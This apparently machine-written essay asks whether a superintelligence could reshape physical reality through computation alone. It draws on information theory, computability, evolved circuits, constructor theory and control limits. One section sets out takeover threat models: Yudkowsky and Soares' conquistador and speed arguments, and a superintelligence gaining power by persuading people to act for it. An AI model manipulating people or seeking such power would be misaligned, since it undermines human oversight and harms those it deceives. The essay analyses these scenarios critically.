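# Can a superintelligence reshape physical reality by computation alone, and is reality fundamentally mathematical?

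## The claim and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. People who speculate about such systems disagree over how much of the physical world one could control. The most extreme claim is that a powerful enough computing system could shape matter, or even the laws of nature, at the deepest level. Some people support this claim with a doctrine from philosophy and physics that reality is itself mathematics or computation. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) traces the doctrine back at least to the Pythagoreans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) credits the computational version to Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin, who proposed that the universe is a giant grid of cells, each updating in steps by a fixed rule.

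Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Physical reality is at bottom mathematics or computation.
2. A superintelligence can carry out any computation that physics allows.
3. So a superintelligence can rewrite physical reality by computing.

The conclusion follows only if carrying out a computation about some part of reality either is a change in that part or causes one. Neither premise states this, so the argument depends on whether premise 1, if true, would imply it.

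### Direct and guided control

"Rewrite physical reality by computing" can mean two very different things. According to the direct claim, running a computation can change the physical world or its laws with no ordinary physical channel to what changes. Picture a computer in a sealed vault, with no network cable, no motor and no human reader. It runs a program that models the electron, the program alters the number that stands for the electron's mass, and electrons everywhere become heavier. (The computer also warms the vault a little. Heat is an ordinary channel, so that does not count.)

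The guided claim is that computation can reshape the world by finding actions that sensors, machines and people then carry out. For example, a program searches millions of candidate molecules and picks one, a chemist makes it, a patient takes it, and a tumour shrinks.

There is already good evidence for modest versions of the guided claim. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists AI systems that have improved circuits for production chips and run tournaments among hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. These outputs change something only when a factory etches the circuit into silicon or somebody gives a patient the drug. Such results are not evidence for or against the direct claim, because we would expect them whether it were true or false. To test it, an experimenter would have to block every ordinary channel between the computer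 and its target and then look for a change in the target.

People easily overlook this distinction when they argue from surprise. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) sets out a popular argument for expecting feats that look like magic. A chimp might feel safe from humans up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and a superintelligence may have strategies that humans are equally unable to predict. That is a reasonable point about the guided claim, but a helicopter is a metal machine that burns fuel and obeys the same physics as the tree. The chimp's mistake about which actions were available to humans gives no reason to think that anyone can act without a channel.

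### What counts as a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. That excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman at the board game Go and at predicting protein structures, respectively, but at little else. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Without the 2010 limit, a group with better tools and more time could match any superintelligence by building one first. A single superintelligence may also consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

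This is a comparison with people, and premise 2 requires much more. A system could outdo every research field on Earth and still be unable to run most of the computations that physics permits. Genewein and colleagues write that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and one limit they list is that some logically possible arrangements of matter may be impossible to realize with finite space and energy. Still, granting premise 2 for the sake of argument does little harm, because the interesting dispute is over what would follow from it.

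### Computation as a physical process

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians prove theorems about, from concrete computation, which takes place in physical systems such as pocket calculators. The claim about superintelligence concerns running machines, so the concrete sense applies. In this sense, a computation is a physical process whose states an observer can read as symbols that change by definite rules.

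Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) argue in *When does a physical system compute?* that matter computes when someone or something uses it to predict the result of an abstract process. To add 2 and 3, for example, someone could encode the numbers by pouring two litres of water into a tall jar and then three more. The water settles according to the laws of physics, and the person reads its level against a scale to get the answer, 5. A laptop goes through the same cycle of encoding, physical change and reading, with voltages in place of water. *When does a control system compute?* (2026), which uses the same framework, notes that the definition doesn't require a computer to be digital or electronic.

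All the force in the jar comes from the water, not from the number 3. Horsman and colleagues call it a category error to look for causation between the abstract computation and the physical device. Someone who accepts premise 1 will object that this assumes the abstract and the physical are separate realms, which premise 1 denies.

The definition also must not count everything as a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises through four values. If those values are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to act as a NOT gate, the circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back to its input. On stricter accounts of computation, the match is spurious. A real NOT gate would also have given the right output if it had started from the other input, whereas a rock at the first temperature may warm or cool depending on the time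 of day. For a similar reason, a forecaster's program computes but, on the ordinary view, the storm it models does not. Defenders of digital physics, the family of views on which the universe is a discrete computation, dispute this claim about the storm. Horsman and colleagues reply that "everything is computation" is either false or just a trivial renaming of physical processes.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

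To control matter, a machine needs information about it, and information theory provides units for measuring that information. The theory began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which set meaning aside and treated a message only as one selection from a set of possible messages.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates this with coloured marbles. Suppose half the marbles in an urn are blue and someone draws two, replacing the first before drawing the second. The probability that neither is blue is one quarter, so learning this provides 2 bits. Engineers also use "bit" for a container of information,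 such as a switch with two stable positions. Such a switch can carry less than one bit of information, and it carries none if everyone already knows it is on.

Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains before the answer arrives. It is the average information over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

If an urn holds four colours in equal numbers, the entropy of one draw is 2 bits. If the proportions are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. The second urn is a little more predictable, so someone recording a long series of draws could use shorter codes for the more common colours and average 1.75 binary digits per draw. When the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

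Shannon took the word "entropy" from physics after noticing that his formula has the same form as the one for entropy in statistical mechanics. There, the uncertainty is about the exact microscopic state of a system, such as the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a box of gas. Someone who knows only the temperature and pressure is missing an enormous number of bits. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) credits Shannon's theorem with making precise the old idea that physical entropy reflects this missing information. Physicists usually give entropy in joules per kelvin, and one bit corresponds to Boltzmann's constant times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

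Careless writers use "information" and "entropy" interchangeably. *What is Information?* (2016) offers a good corrective: "Entropy is what you don't know, information is what you know." Knowledge has to be about something, and mutual information measures how much of it one quantity gives about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

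Pinkard and Waller imagine objects of various shapes and colours, and an observer who sees only a black-and-white photograph of one. If the four possible colours are equally likely, the observer needs 2 bits of information to identify the object's colour. Suppose stars and discs are always blue or green, in equal numbers, and all other shapes are always yellow or grey, in equal numbers. Seeing the shape then leaves two equally likely colours, so the photograph supplies 1 bit. If shape and colour are independent, the photograph supplies no information about colour, however sharp it is. Likewise, any sensor a superintelligence might rely on gives information about something it doesn't measure directly only if that is statistically related to what it measures.

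### Computable and undecidable

The phrase "any computation that physics allows" in Premise 2 is narrower than it sounds. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". The digits of pi never end, but pi is computable because a short program can produce any finite number of them and then stop. In general, something is computable if a program can work it out to any required precision and then stop. Turing made "program" exact by defining an idealized device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Every ordinary computer can do anything a Turing machine can, within the limits of its time and memory.

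Most functions are not computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows this with a counting argument. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many functions from strings to strings for any such list. It also says there is good reason to believe that no usable physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. If that is right, a superintelligence under premise 2 can compute at most what a Turing machine with a very long tape can.

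A class of questions is undecidable when no single program answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which derives from Turing's paper and asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always tell. Then H could be used to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about what D does when run on its own text, so H cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so a faster computer or a cleverer programmer cannot get round it. Many individual cases can still be solved, such as a program that prints one word and ends.

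Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" relative to a set of axioms if those axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (Wolfram, 2009) describes how Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the standard axioms of arithmetic leave some statements undecidable, and that no finite set of additional axioms would settle them all.

### Three statements about mathematics and the world

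Premise 1 often gains plausibility from its neighbours. Three different statements sound alike, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

*Mathematics describes the world.* This means that people can represent physical things by mathematical objects, calculate with those objects, and get predictions that agree with measurement closely enough for the purpose at hand. Horsman and colleagues emphasize that the acceptable gap depends on the purpose. An undergraduate measuring a well-studied device tolerates a larger gap than a team looking for the Higgs boson. They also point out that one thing can have several descriptions. A physicist may treat the same rubidium atom as a quantum bit or as a system with many orbitals. A description can also differ from the thing it describes. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent AI result that proves "finite-time blowup" in a version of the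 Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Blowup means that some quantity in a solution becomes infinite after a finite time. Nobody expects this to happen to the water in a pipe. The equations treat water as perfectly continuous, but it consists of molecules.

*The world can be computed.* This means that a program given the laws and the starting state could work out what happens next, or the probabilities of what happens next, to any required precision. Genewein and colleagues call a version of this a widely accepted conjecture, though they note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed otherwise. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Aaronson estimates that if the cosmological constant really is constant, the observable universe amounts to about 10¹²² quantum bits, which a computer could in principle simulate. The claim leaves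 open whether anyone could build that computer or learn the starting state.

The claim that *the world is mathematics* means that the world is a structure of abstract elements and the relations between them, so a complete list of those elements and relations would leave nothing out. Tegmark contrasts his hypothesis that external reality is a mathematical structure with the customary view in physics textbooks that mathematics describes external reality.

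The three statements make different claims. Forecasters compute the weather without supposing that rain is a mathematical object. Mathematics also contains many functions that no program can compute, so a world could be entirely mathematical and still be beyond any computer; Tegmark has to add computability as a further hypothesis. Even careful writers can easily confuse one statement with another. Wolfram considers a universe that runs on one simple rule, so that working out its future would be like working out the digits of pi, and remarks that this "in some sense" reduces all of physics to mathematics. A reader could take him to mean that the world can be computed or that it is mathematics. Premise 1 requires the second claim, or the same claim with computation in place of mathematics, and a person can reject that claim while accepting the other two statements.

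## How a running program affects the world outside it

Existing computers affect the world through physical links that engineers can trace, whether or not reality is fundamentally mathematical. When a running program changes a bit, electric charge moves. The main memory of an ordinary computer stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and a 0 and a 1 differ by tens of thousands of electrons.

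Suppose a program controls a roof vent in a greenhouse. A sensor reports 30 °C, and the program compares that number with a limit and sets an output bit to 1. Charge flows onto a wire and raises its voltage from zero to about three volts. The wire leads to a larger transistor between a power supply and a motor, and the charge's electric field lets current flow through the transistor to the motor. The current magnetizes the motor's coils, which push against magnets on the shaft. The shaft turns a gear, which opens the vent.

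The motor is an actuator, anything that turns a signal into a physical effect. A person can also be an actuator. If the program displays "open the vent" on a screen, light from the screen changes molecules in a gardener's eyes, and the gardener's nerves then signal the muscles that open the vent.

Almost all the energy that opens the vent comes from the motor's power supply, and the bit only controls whether the motor receives it. Raising a five-kilogram window by 20 centimetres takes about 10 joules, roughly 10¹⁵ times as much as charging one memory cell. If someone cuts the motor's cable, the vent will stay shut even when the program sets the same bit.

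Besides its intended outputs, a running computer always has other physical effects. Electrical resistance warms the chip, and rapidly changing currents give off radio waves. An eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver can sometimes work out from those waves what the machine is doing.

### Circuits that used unplanned physics

Effects that designers usually ignore can also become part of a computation. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry changes when different bits are loaded into its memory. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. That would be easy with a clock to time the waves,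 but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million.

A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, designed the circuit. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and loaded each onto the real chip. It then played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining strings, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping a few bits at random. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full 5,000 generations took two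 to three weeks.

Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Thompson identified them by holding cells at a constant output and checking whether the circuit performed worse. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet performance dropped when he held them constant. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The cells were designed for digital logic, in which voltages are either fully high or fully low, but the circuit apparently relied on the continuous voltages in between.

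This made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. It worked across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Moving the best design to another region of the same chip cut its score by about 7 per cent, although 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Some retellings exaggerate this fragility. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for example, states that the circuit works only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. But chips of the same model do differ. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs under the same conditions and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz.

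*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger case. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in many patterns by opening and closing electronic switches. The goal was a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell provided none. A genetic algorithm again chose the settings, and 10 of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

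Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. The scoring formula gave credit for a strong output even if it was only noise, because the search had never got started in earlier trials without that credit. These circuits produced weak signals of rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby PCs and amplifying them. The board's printed metal tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the input the very high impedance that this kind of receiver needs. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

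The proper oscillators also had odd dependencies. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only with an oscilloscope attached to measure them, because current was reaching ground through it.

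Neither experiment supports the direct claim. The evolved radio was a receiver that amplified waves the PCs were already giving off. Both experiments involved familiar influences, such as heat, stray electric fields and mains wiring, and the circuits faltered when someone interfered with these. The experiments show how hard it would be to block all such channels, which a test of the direct claim would require. A vault with no network cable still has a power supply, and if something odd happened outside it, a leak would be a much better explanation than a new kind of causation.

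These results give the guided claim modest support. A blind search with no built-in knowledge of radio found a channel that its designers had not thought of, so a superintelligence might find many more. But the search needed physical hardware, and Thompson's algorithm ran about a quarter of a million trials on a real chip. When Layzell simulated the oscillators, with all the stray capacitance he expected in the physical circuit, they did not oscillate.

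### Software and the hardware that interprets it

The same 1,800 bits behaved differently in different corners of Thompson's chip, which makes it hard to say what the bits do by themselves. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that they do nothing by themselves. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind acting through a hardware body "computational dualism" and says it repeats the mistake of René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland.

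A text editor displays the bits 01000001 as the letter A, a calculator may treat them as the number 65, and an FPGA could use them to set eight switches. Bennett writes the general relation as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the environment in which the system pursues its goals. The results depend on f₂(f₁), so a claim about how well f₁ performs on its own is incomplete.

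Bennett's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that gives more weight to simpler programs when it predicts events. Researchers at first took AIXI to be an upper bound on intelligence. However, a program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so its simplicity depends on the machine that runs it. The choice of machine makes only a limited difference to the number of errors if the agent only has to predict. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that when the agent also has to act, this choice undermines the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

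If software is, in Bennett's words, "nothing more than the configuration of hardware", the direct claim loses much of its intuitive appeal. A running program would then be matter in one arrangement acting on other matter, with no separate realm of computation involved. Bennett does not reject computational views of nature, and even proposes a theory in which everything is a computational system and the laws of nature serve as the interpreter. So a person can hold something close to premise 1 and still deny that programs have powers apart from their hardware.

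Bennett goes further and concludes that general-purpose AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. Software's dependence on hardware is not enough to show this. Engineers design digital chips so that small physical differences do not affect the output. A clock gives every voltage time to settle at high or low before the next step, so the same program produces the same results on millions of machines. Thompson's circuit was sensitive to these differences because he had removed such constraints. On reliable hardware, it makes sense to ask which of two programs is more capable. A program that depends on hardware could still do a great deal if it ran in a data centre and could send instructions to a factory.

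### What the right knowledge can achieve

The guided claim is much better supported. Its most general form comes from David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing. The newsletter article *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he considers all conceivable transformations of physical objects. Some never happen because a law of nature forbids them, such as communication faster than light. Some happen spontaneously, as when hydrogen forms stars. Others, such as turning air and water into trees, happen only where the necessary knowledge is present, for instance in genes or brains. Deutsch concludes that anything the laws do not forbid is "achievable given the right knowledge".

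Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, defends the principle by elimination. He considers a transformation that no law forbids but that nobody can bring about. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or wealth, more of either could remove it. If the obstacle would remain no matter what anyone learned, then the statement that it always remains would itself be a law of nature, which contradicts the assumption that no law forbids the transformation.

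Constructor theory is Deutsch's proposal to restate all of physics in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. Chemical catalysts and factories only approximate this, because real constructors make errors and wear out. A transformation is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and how durably something could perform it. A machine that stops when its battery runs down is not a constructor unless the description of its task lists charged batteries among its inputs.

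Critics often call the principle a tautology, because it seems to mean only that we can do whatever we know how to do. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* answers that the principle has substance because it claims there are no other barriers. That is fair, but the argument by elimination works only because Deutsch counts every permanent obstacle as a law. The principle therefore cannot be used to tell in advance which feats are possible. Nor does anyone have the final list of laws. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, finds many of its arguments persuasive. But he objects that Deutsch's fallibilism, the view that our best theories may well be false, undermines some of Deutsch's claims about quantum theory. The same caution applies to any list of permitted transformations that a superintelligence might draw up from current physics.

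*Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) makes explicit that a "possible" transformation may never happen, because nobody may ever build a constructor for it and give it the right material. According to Deutsch and Marletto's *Constructor theory of time* (2025), the description of a task also does not specify how long a constructor would take to perform it.

The main obstacle to getting from this principle to control by computation alone is that knowledge has physical effects only through a constructor. Deutsch's own account of protein manufacture illustrates this. A ribosome, a large molecular machine inside the cell, joins amino acids into proteins with the help of enzymes and chemical fuel. A strand of RNA specifies which protein it makes. Without the ribosome, the RNA still carries the specification, but no protein forms. Likewise, even if a superintelligence works out a perfect design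 for a molecule, the molecule won't exist until something builds it.

### Machines that build machines

A constructor might do much more if it could build other constructors. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began to study a universal constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe, including another universal constructor. His design consists of coded instructions and a machine that reads them. The machine follows the instructions to build a new machine, and it also copies them without interpreting them, so that the new machine has its own set.

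Marletto (2014) recounts in *Constructor Theory of Life* that von Neumann tried to work this out in terms of atoms and did not succeed. His only working model was in a cellular automaton, a rule-governed grid of cells like the one Zuse and Fredkin took the universe to be. Building something in such a grid just means changing the states of cells, with no ore to mine or fuel to burn. Marletto objects that the model is disconnected from actual physics and so cannot show that our laws permit a machine of this kind.

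Living cells are better evidence. A photosynthetic single-celled organism takes in light and small molecules and produces another cell, plus waste. Its DNA contains the instructions, which the rest of the cell copies and follows. Marletto argues that this is possible under any laws of physics that allow digital information to exist in physical form, given enough time and energy, even if the design of organisms isn't built into those laws. Marletto adds that under such laws, anything that reproduces itself accurately must have the two parts that von Neumann described. So machines the size of a bacterium can copy themselves from simple ingredients, and a superintelligence might learn to write new instructions for them.

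A bacterium makes more bacteria, which is far from being able to make any object. A genome stored on a hard disk also has no biological effect until a laboratory synthesizes the DNA and puts it into a working cell. This requirement is easier to meet because laboratories that accept orders already exist, but the first step still has to go through existing equipment and people.

Deutsch thinks a universal constructor in the full sense is possible. He reasons that programmable robots with human-like hands could follow any instructions that human engineers could. If non-human beings could do things we cannot, they could build robots for those tasks, and someone could combine their robots with ours. He finds it implausible that a law of nature would prevent this. The user of such a machine would supply only a program, so of the cases the guided claim covers, this is about the closest to reshaping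 matter by computation.

The possibility of a universal constructor is still a conjecture. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) write in *Tests of constructor theory* that they expect a proof to exist, and they list the theory of the universal constructor among the more speculative parts of their programme. They also expect the machine to be macroscopic, and it would have to find its own power and raw materials and maintain itself. Even with a perfect program, it would therefore still need energy to rearrange matter.

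### From faster thinking to physical power

Deutsch's principle concerns what could happen eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, make a more immediate argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (2025). They point out that some human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. The conquistadors' brains did not differ significantly in size or architecture from those of the people they conquered, whereas a machine could have far larger advantages over humans.

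Yudkowsky and Soares use speed to illustrate what physics permits. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand consecutive switching operations to match one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through about 27 years' worth of human thought in a day. It would not need sleep, and it could make copies of itself that share what they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take.

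The example of the conquistadors only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had steel weapons, horses and many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had already ravaged the city. Resistance to smallpox was not an intellectual advantage, and even the best plan would have achieved little if the Spanish had stayed in Europe. But the alliances do support Yudkowsky and Soares, because Cortés gained most of his army through negotiation. A superintelligence that could persuade people could use whatever those people control.

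The speed argument has a different weakness, which is that faster thinking does not speed up actuators. Even a quick-growing bacterium needs about 20 minutes to divide, and experiments and institutions add their own delays. Bennett also notes that more intelligence is not always useful. It would probably not improve most people's driving, and it cannot help anyone find meaning in random noise. A superintelligence's speed should therefore help a great deal in choosing which molecule to make, but much less in growing the cells that make it.

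## The information and energy needed to control matter

Even a superintelligence with excellent actuators would need information about whatever it was trying to control. Controlling something means narrowing the range of states it may end up in. Suppose the air in a greenhouse could reach any temperature within a range of 40 degrees, all equally likely, and a controller with a vent keeps it within a range of 10. This cuts the possibilities to a quarter, which removes 2 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. The remaining states must also be the right ones, since a greenhouse held at exactly 60 °C is very predictable but too hot for tomatoes to survive.

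### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a game, played on the table below, to express a basic limit on control. One player represents the disturbances and picks a row. The other player is the controller, who sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the controller wants an *a*. For example, the rows might be gusts of wind and the columns rudder positions, and *a* could mean that the boat stays on course.

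| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The controller can get *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can at best limit the game to two outcomes. With only one response available, it gets a different outcome for every disturbance, so it does not reduce the number of outcomes.

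More generally, suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column. A table with r disturbances and c responses then produces at least r/c different outcomes, so nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the rule becomes:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Because each response has to match a disturbance, information about the disturbance must reach the controller in time. A controller's power to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

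One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. The total is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the 10 million that complete control would require. A superintelligence in the general's place would receive the same messages. It might notice a pattern in the enemy's movements, in which case their true variety would be smaller than it looked and control would require fewer bits. If there were no pattern, its intelligence would not make up the shortfall.

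Ashby points out that no new machine or element could overturn the law, because it is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a table. It therefore also applies to the direct claim. Even if a computer could move atoms without a physical channel, it would still have to find out where they were before it could put them in place.

The players in Ashby's game can see the whole table, but a real controller has to learn which actions lead to which results. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information about those rules the best possible policy contains, where a policy is a list of which action to take in each state. They assume an environment with n states and m actions in which all possible rules are equally likely beforehand. Each action is then equally likely to be the best one in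 any state, so the policy contains n log₂ m bits of information about the rules. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, on top of any information about the current state.

### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd proved a related limit in terms of entropy. They compared a controller that measures a system before acting with one that acts blind:

ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X;C)

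The left side is the entropy that the measuring controller removes. ΔH(blind) is the most entropy that any action could remove without a measurement, starting from the mix of initial states that best suits that action. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state, X, and the controller's state, C. Each bit of information gained by measurement therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH(blind).

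The simplest example is a controller that must set a random bit to 0. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without measuring the bit, the controller gets 0 half the time, whether it always flips the bit, never flips it, or tosses a coin to decide. The full bit of entropy remains, however long the controller computes before acting. If it can measure the bit, it flips a 1 and leaves a 0, so the result is always 0. One bit of measurement has then removed one bit of entropy, the most the theorem permits.

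Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), extend the example to an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, then in 10 per cent of cases the bit ends up as 1, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the bit and the sensor's reading.

The theorem has a short proof. A measurement reduces the controller's uncertainty about the system by I(X;C) on average, which leaves a narrower set of possibilities. The controller can do no more with that set than a blind controller that started with it, so the action reduces the uncertainty by at most a further ΔH(blind). Adding the two amounts gives the limit.

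Intelligence still matters, because a better controller can do more with the same sensor. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures an object's distance from a target and then moves the object back by that amount. Suppose the sensor's typical error is as large as the object's typical distance from the target. Moving the object by the full reading then leaves it typically as far away as before, because the sensor's error replaces the original distance. Moving it by half the reading shortens the typical distance by about 30 per cent. This removes half a bit of entropy, which is all the information the reading contained. Working out the right fraction takes thought, but further thought cannot get more than half a bit from that reading.

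### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

The connection between information and energy goes back to a thought experiment from 1867, which Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues recount in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, at a door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon lets only fast molecules pass to the right and only slow ones to the left, so the right side becomes hot and the left side cold. An engine could run on the temperature difference. The demon thus seems to extract useful work from gas at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

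In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule bouncing around in a box whose walls are at temperature T. Someone slides a partition into the middle and checks which half the molecule is in. If it is on the left, the person pushes a piston in from the right, which takes no work because that half is empty, and then removes the partition. The molecule strikes the piston and drives it back, while heat from the walls replaces the energy the molecule loses. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so it does kT ln 2 of work as the volume doubles. The box is back in its original condition, and heat has become work. The person needs one bit of information, which half the molecule is in, to know where to put the piston.

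The second law still holds because the demon's operation increases entropy elsewhere. The physicist Léon Brillouin thought that this increase came from acquiring the information. In 1982 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that measurement can in principle avoid it. On Bennett's account, entropy increases elsewhere when the demon clears its memory for the next measurement, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit (Landauer's limit).

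Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a general limit on the work that feedback can extract:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I

W is the work extracted from a system whose surroundings are at temperature T. F is the system's free energy, the part of its energy that can do work at that temperature, and ΔF is the change in it. I is the mutual information from the measurement, in natural units (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69). With no measurement, I is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary second law. In a cycle that returns the system to its starting state, ΔF is zero, so each bit yields at most kT ln 2 of work, a limit that Szilard's engine reaches.

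Sagawa and Ueda's derivation makes idealizing assumptions, such as a perfectly reversible feedback step. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) gives a more general inequality that does not require them.

At room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. A terabyte of perfect measurements, about 8 trillion bits, would let the engine extract 23 billionths of a joule, roughly enough to lift a mosquito by a millimetre. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) explains that the engine draws this energy from random thermal motion in its surroundings, not from the information itself. The information allows the controller to exploit the motions that go the right way.

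### The experiment of Toyabe and colleagues

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built a device of this kind in *Information heat engine* (2010). They fixed a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to the glass ceiling of a liquid-filled chamber. The pair hung from a single point, so collisions with the surrounding molecules made it rotate at random. Electrodes on the floor produced a field in which the pair's energy depended on its angle, like the height of a ball on a spiral staircase. The energy difference between steps was comparable to kT, so thermal motion sometimes carried the pair up a step but more often down.

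A camera and a computer checked the angle of the pair of beads every 44 milliseconds. The computer inverted the pattern of the field, turning peaks into valleys, only if the pair had wandered into a chosen region. The pair then usually settled in the next valley up the staircase, and the slope behind it kept it from sliding back. Toyabe and colleagues chose the region so that the switch itself always lowered the pair's energy, which means the field was not simply lifting the beads.

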